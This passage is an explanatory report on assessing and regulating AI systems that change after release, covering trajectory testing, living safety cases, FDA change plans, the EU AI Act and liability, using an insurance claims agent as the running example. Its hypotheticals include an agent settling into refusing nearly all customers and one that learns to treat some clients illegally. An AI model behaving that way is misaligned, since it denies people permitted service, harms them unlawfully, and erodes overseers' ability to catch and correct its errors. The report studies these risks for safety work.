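However, the updated model doesn't behave like the released one, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that tests of the release apply to it. Over a full cycle of six updates, the model's score on one test of common sense fell by 13.7 points. In another experiment, training had gone badly wrong, and moving every weight back inside its interval didn't help. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next fragments of text it is choosing between, was 2.1 million, compared with less than 30 for one of the released models. Limiting a model's weights is therefore a poor way to limit its behaviour, as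 the two-weight model also showed.

Bakman and colleagues conclude in a short version of their paper that anyone certifying a model that will change must examine its weights, its update method or its behaviour after the update. Examining the weights would be attractive if researchers could identify the parts of a model that make it refuse improper requests and check that those parts survived. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected after its engine has modified itself. Such checks could run after every update, but today's methods for understanding a model's internals mostly assume that the model stays the same.

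### Testing how a model learns

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating the whole course of a system's learning, which they call its trajectory. Before release, evaluators would run the system through long simulated use, with users who react to what it does, and let it learn as it would in service. At regular intervals, they would pause the learning and measure what it can do and what it tends to do. They would use these records to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy will change.

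The insurer's supplier might run five copies of the agent through a simulated year. One could have a patient supervisor, another a hurried one, and a third many customers who are grateful for payments they shouldn't have received. This is closer to what an employer learns during probation than a test of one version would be, because it tests how the agent responds to experience.

Gathering this evidence also takes a lot of simulation, because a whole simulated year counts as only one observation. The supplier can measure each copy many times during the year, but those measurements aren't independent because they come from the same history. If none of the five copies goes wrong, the chance that another one would could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The supplier would need about 60 runs without a failure to bring that upper limit below 5%.

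Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles that more runs might not overcome. The system might be chaotic, like the weather, so that two copies with almost identical experience end up behaving very differently and nobody can forecast their behaviour far ahead. It might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, only some of which appear in the simulation. For example, an agent could become steadily more careful in every test and then, in an office with unusual customers, settle into refusing nearly everyone.

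Nobody knows how common these problems are. One example is enough to prove that a system has one of them, but a hundred smooth runs can't rule it out. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to start by studying today's systems, which already learn through context and memory, and to use the results to design more predictable ones. A developer might choose an update rule that makes small differences shrink over time, or add a circuit breaker that pauses learning when behaviour changes too fast.

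### Keeping the safety case up to date

After an update, the insurer needs to revise its safety case for letting the agent settle small claims alone, but some of it is still current. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a traditional safety case stays largely valid until the design next changes. For AI systems, which can change without notice, the paper proposes linking each claim in the argument to current test results and monitoring, and keeping a separate safety case for each version of the system.

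This makes it easier to see which parts an update affects.

| Evidence in the insurer's safety case | After the developer retrains the model |
|---|---|
| The payment system blocks transfers above $1,000 | Still applies, because it doesn't depend on the model |
| The old version handled 200 claims without a mistake | Supports the new version only through an argument that the update did no harm |
| The old version refused every invented claim in a test | The insurer should repeat the test |
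| The supervisor catches most mistakes in the claims she reads | May no longer apply, if the new mistakes are harder to see |

The last row is easy to miss because the supervisor hasn't changed. But retraining on her corrections tends to leave the errors she overlooks, so the insurer should measure again how many of the model's errors she catches.

When people revise a safety case often, they can also fall into the habit of finding new reasons for the same conclusion. The insurer could reduce that risk by deciding before each update what result would make it withdraw the agent's permissions.

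### How regulators treat planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how this works for devices that use AI. The manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what their effects might be. The FDA reviews this plan along with the device, and the manufacturer then doesn't need to submit each change in the plan separately.

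The law behind this, U.S. Code's *21 U.S.C. § 360e-4 Predetermined Change Control Plans For Devices*, allows the exemption only for changes consistent with the approved plan. A general promise that the device will keep improving isn't enough. An earlier FDA draft on devices in general, quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, recommended only "a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". A plan to retrain a scanner's software on images from a new type of camera might qualify, but a plan to let it learn whatever its users reward would be much harder to defend, because nobody could say in advance what needed testing.

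A manufacturer can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. The U.S. Code also limits this comparison to the version that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan, which helps prevent gradual decline. If each version could be 2% less accurate than the one before, the tenth successor would be about 18% less accurate than the original, even though every comparison had looked acceptable.

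The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, similarly requires a new conformity assessment when a system it classes as high-risk is substantially modified. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. Like the American plan, this favors developers who can specify beforehand how their system will change.

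An AI agent that settles household claims probably falls outside both sets of rules, so the insurer and its suppliers have to decide who checks an update and who pays if it goes wrong. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) imagines a developer whose general model doesn't discriminate. A software company adapts the model for insurance, and an insurance agent's daily use unintentionally teaches it to treat some clients illegally. The insurance agent caused the change but is probably the least able to detect it. Wilf-Townsend sees no obvious answer to who should be liable.

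When the developer retrains the model, the division of work is a little clearer. The developer knows what changed, and the insurer has claims that the model has never seen. Their contract could require the developer to announce each update and keep the old version available for a month, so that the insurer can test the new version on those claims before switching.
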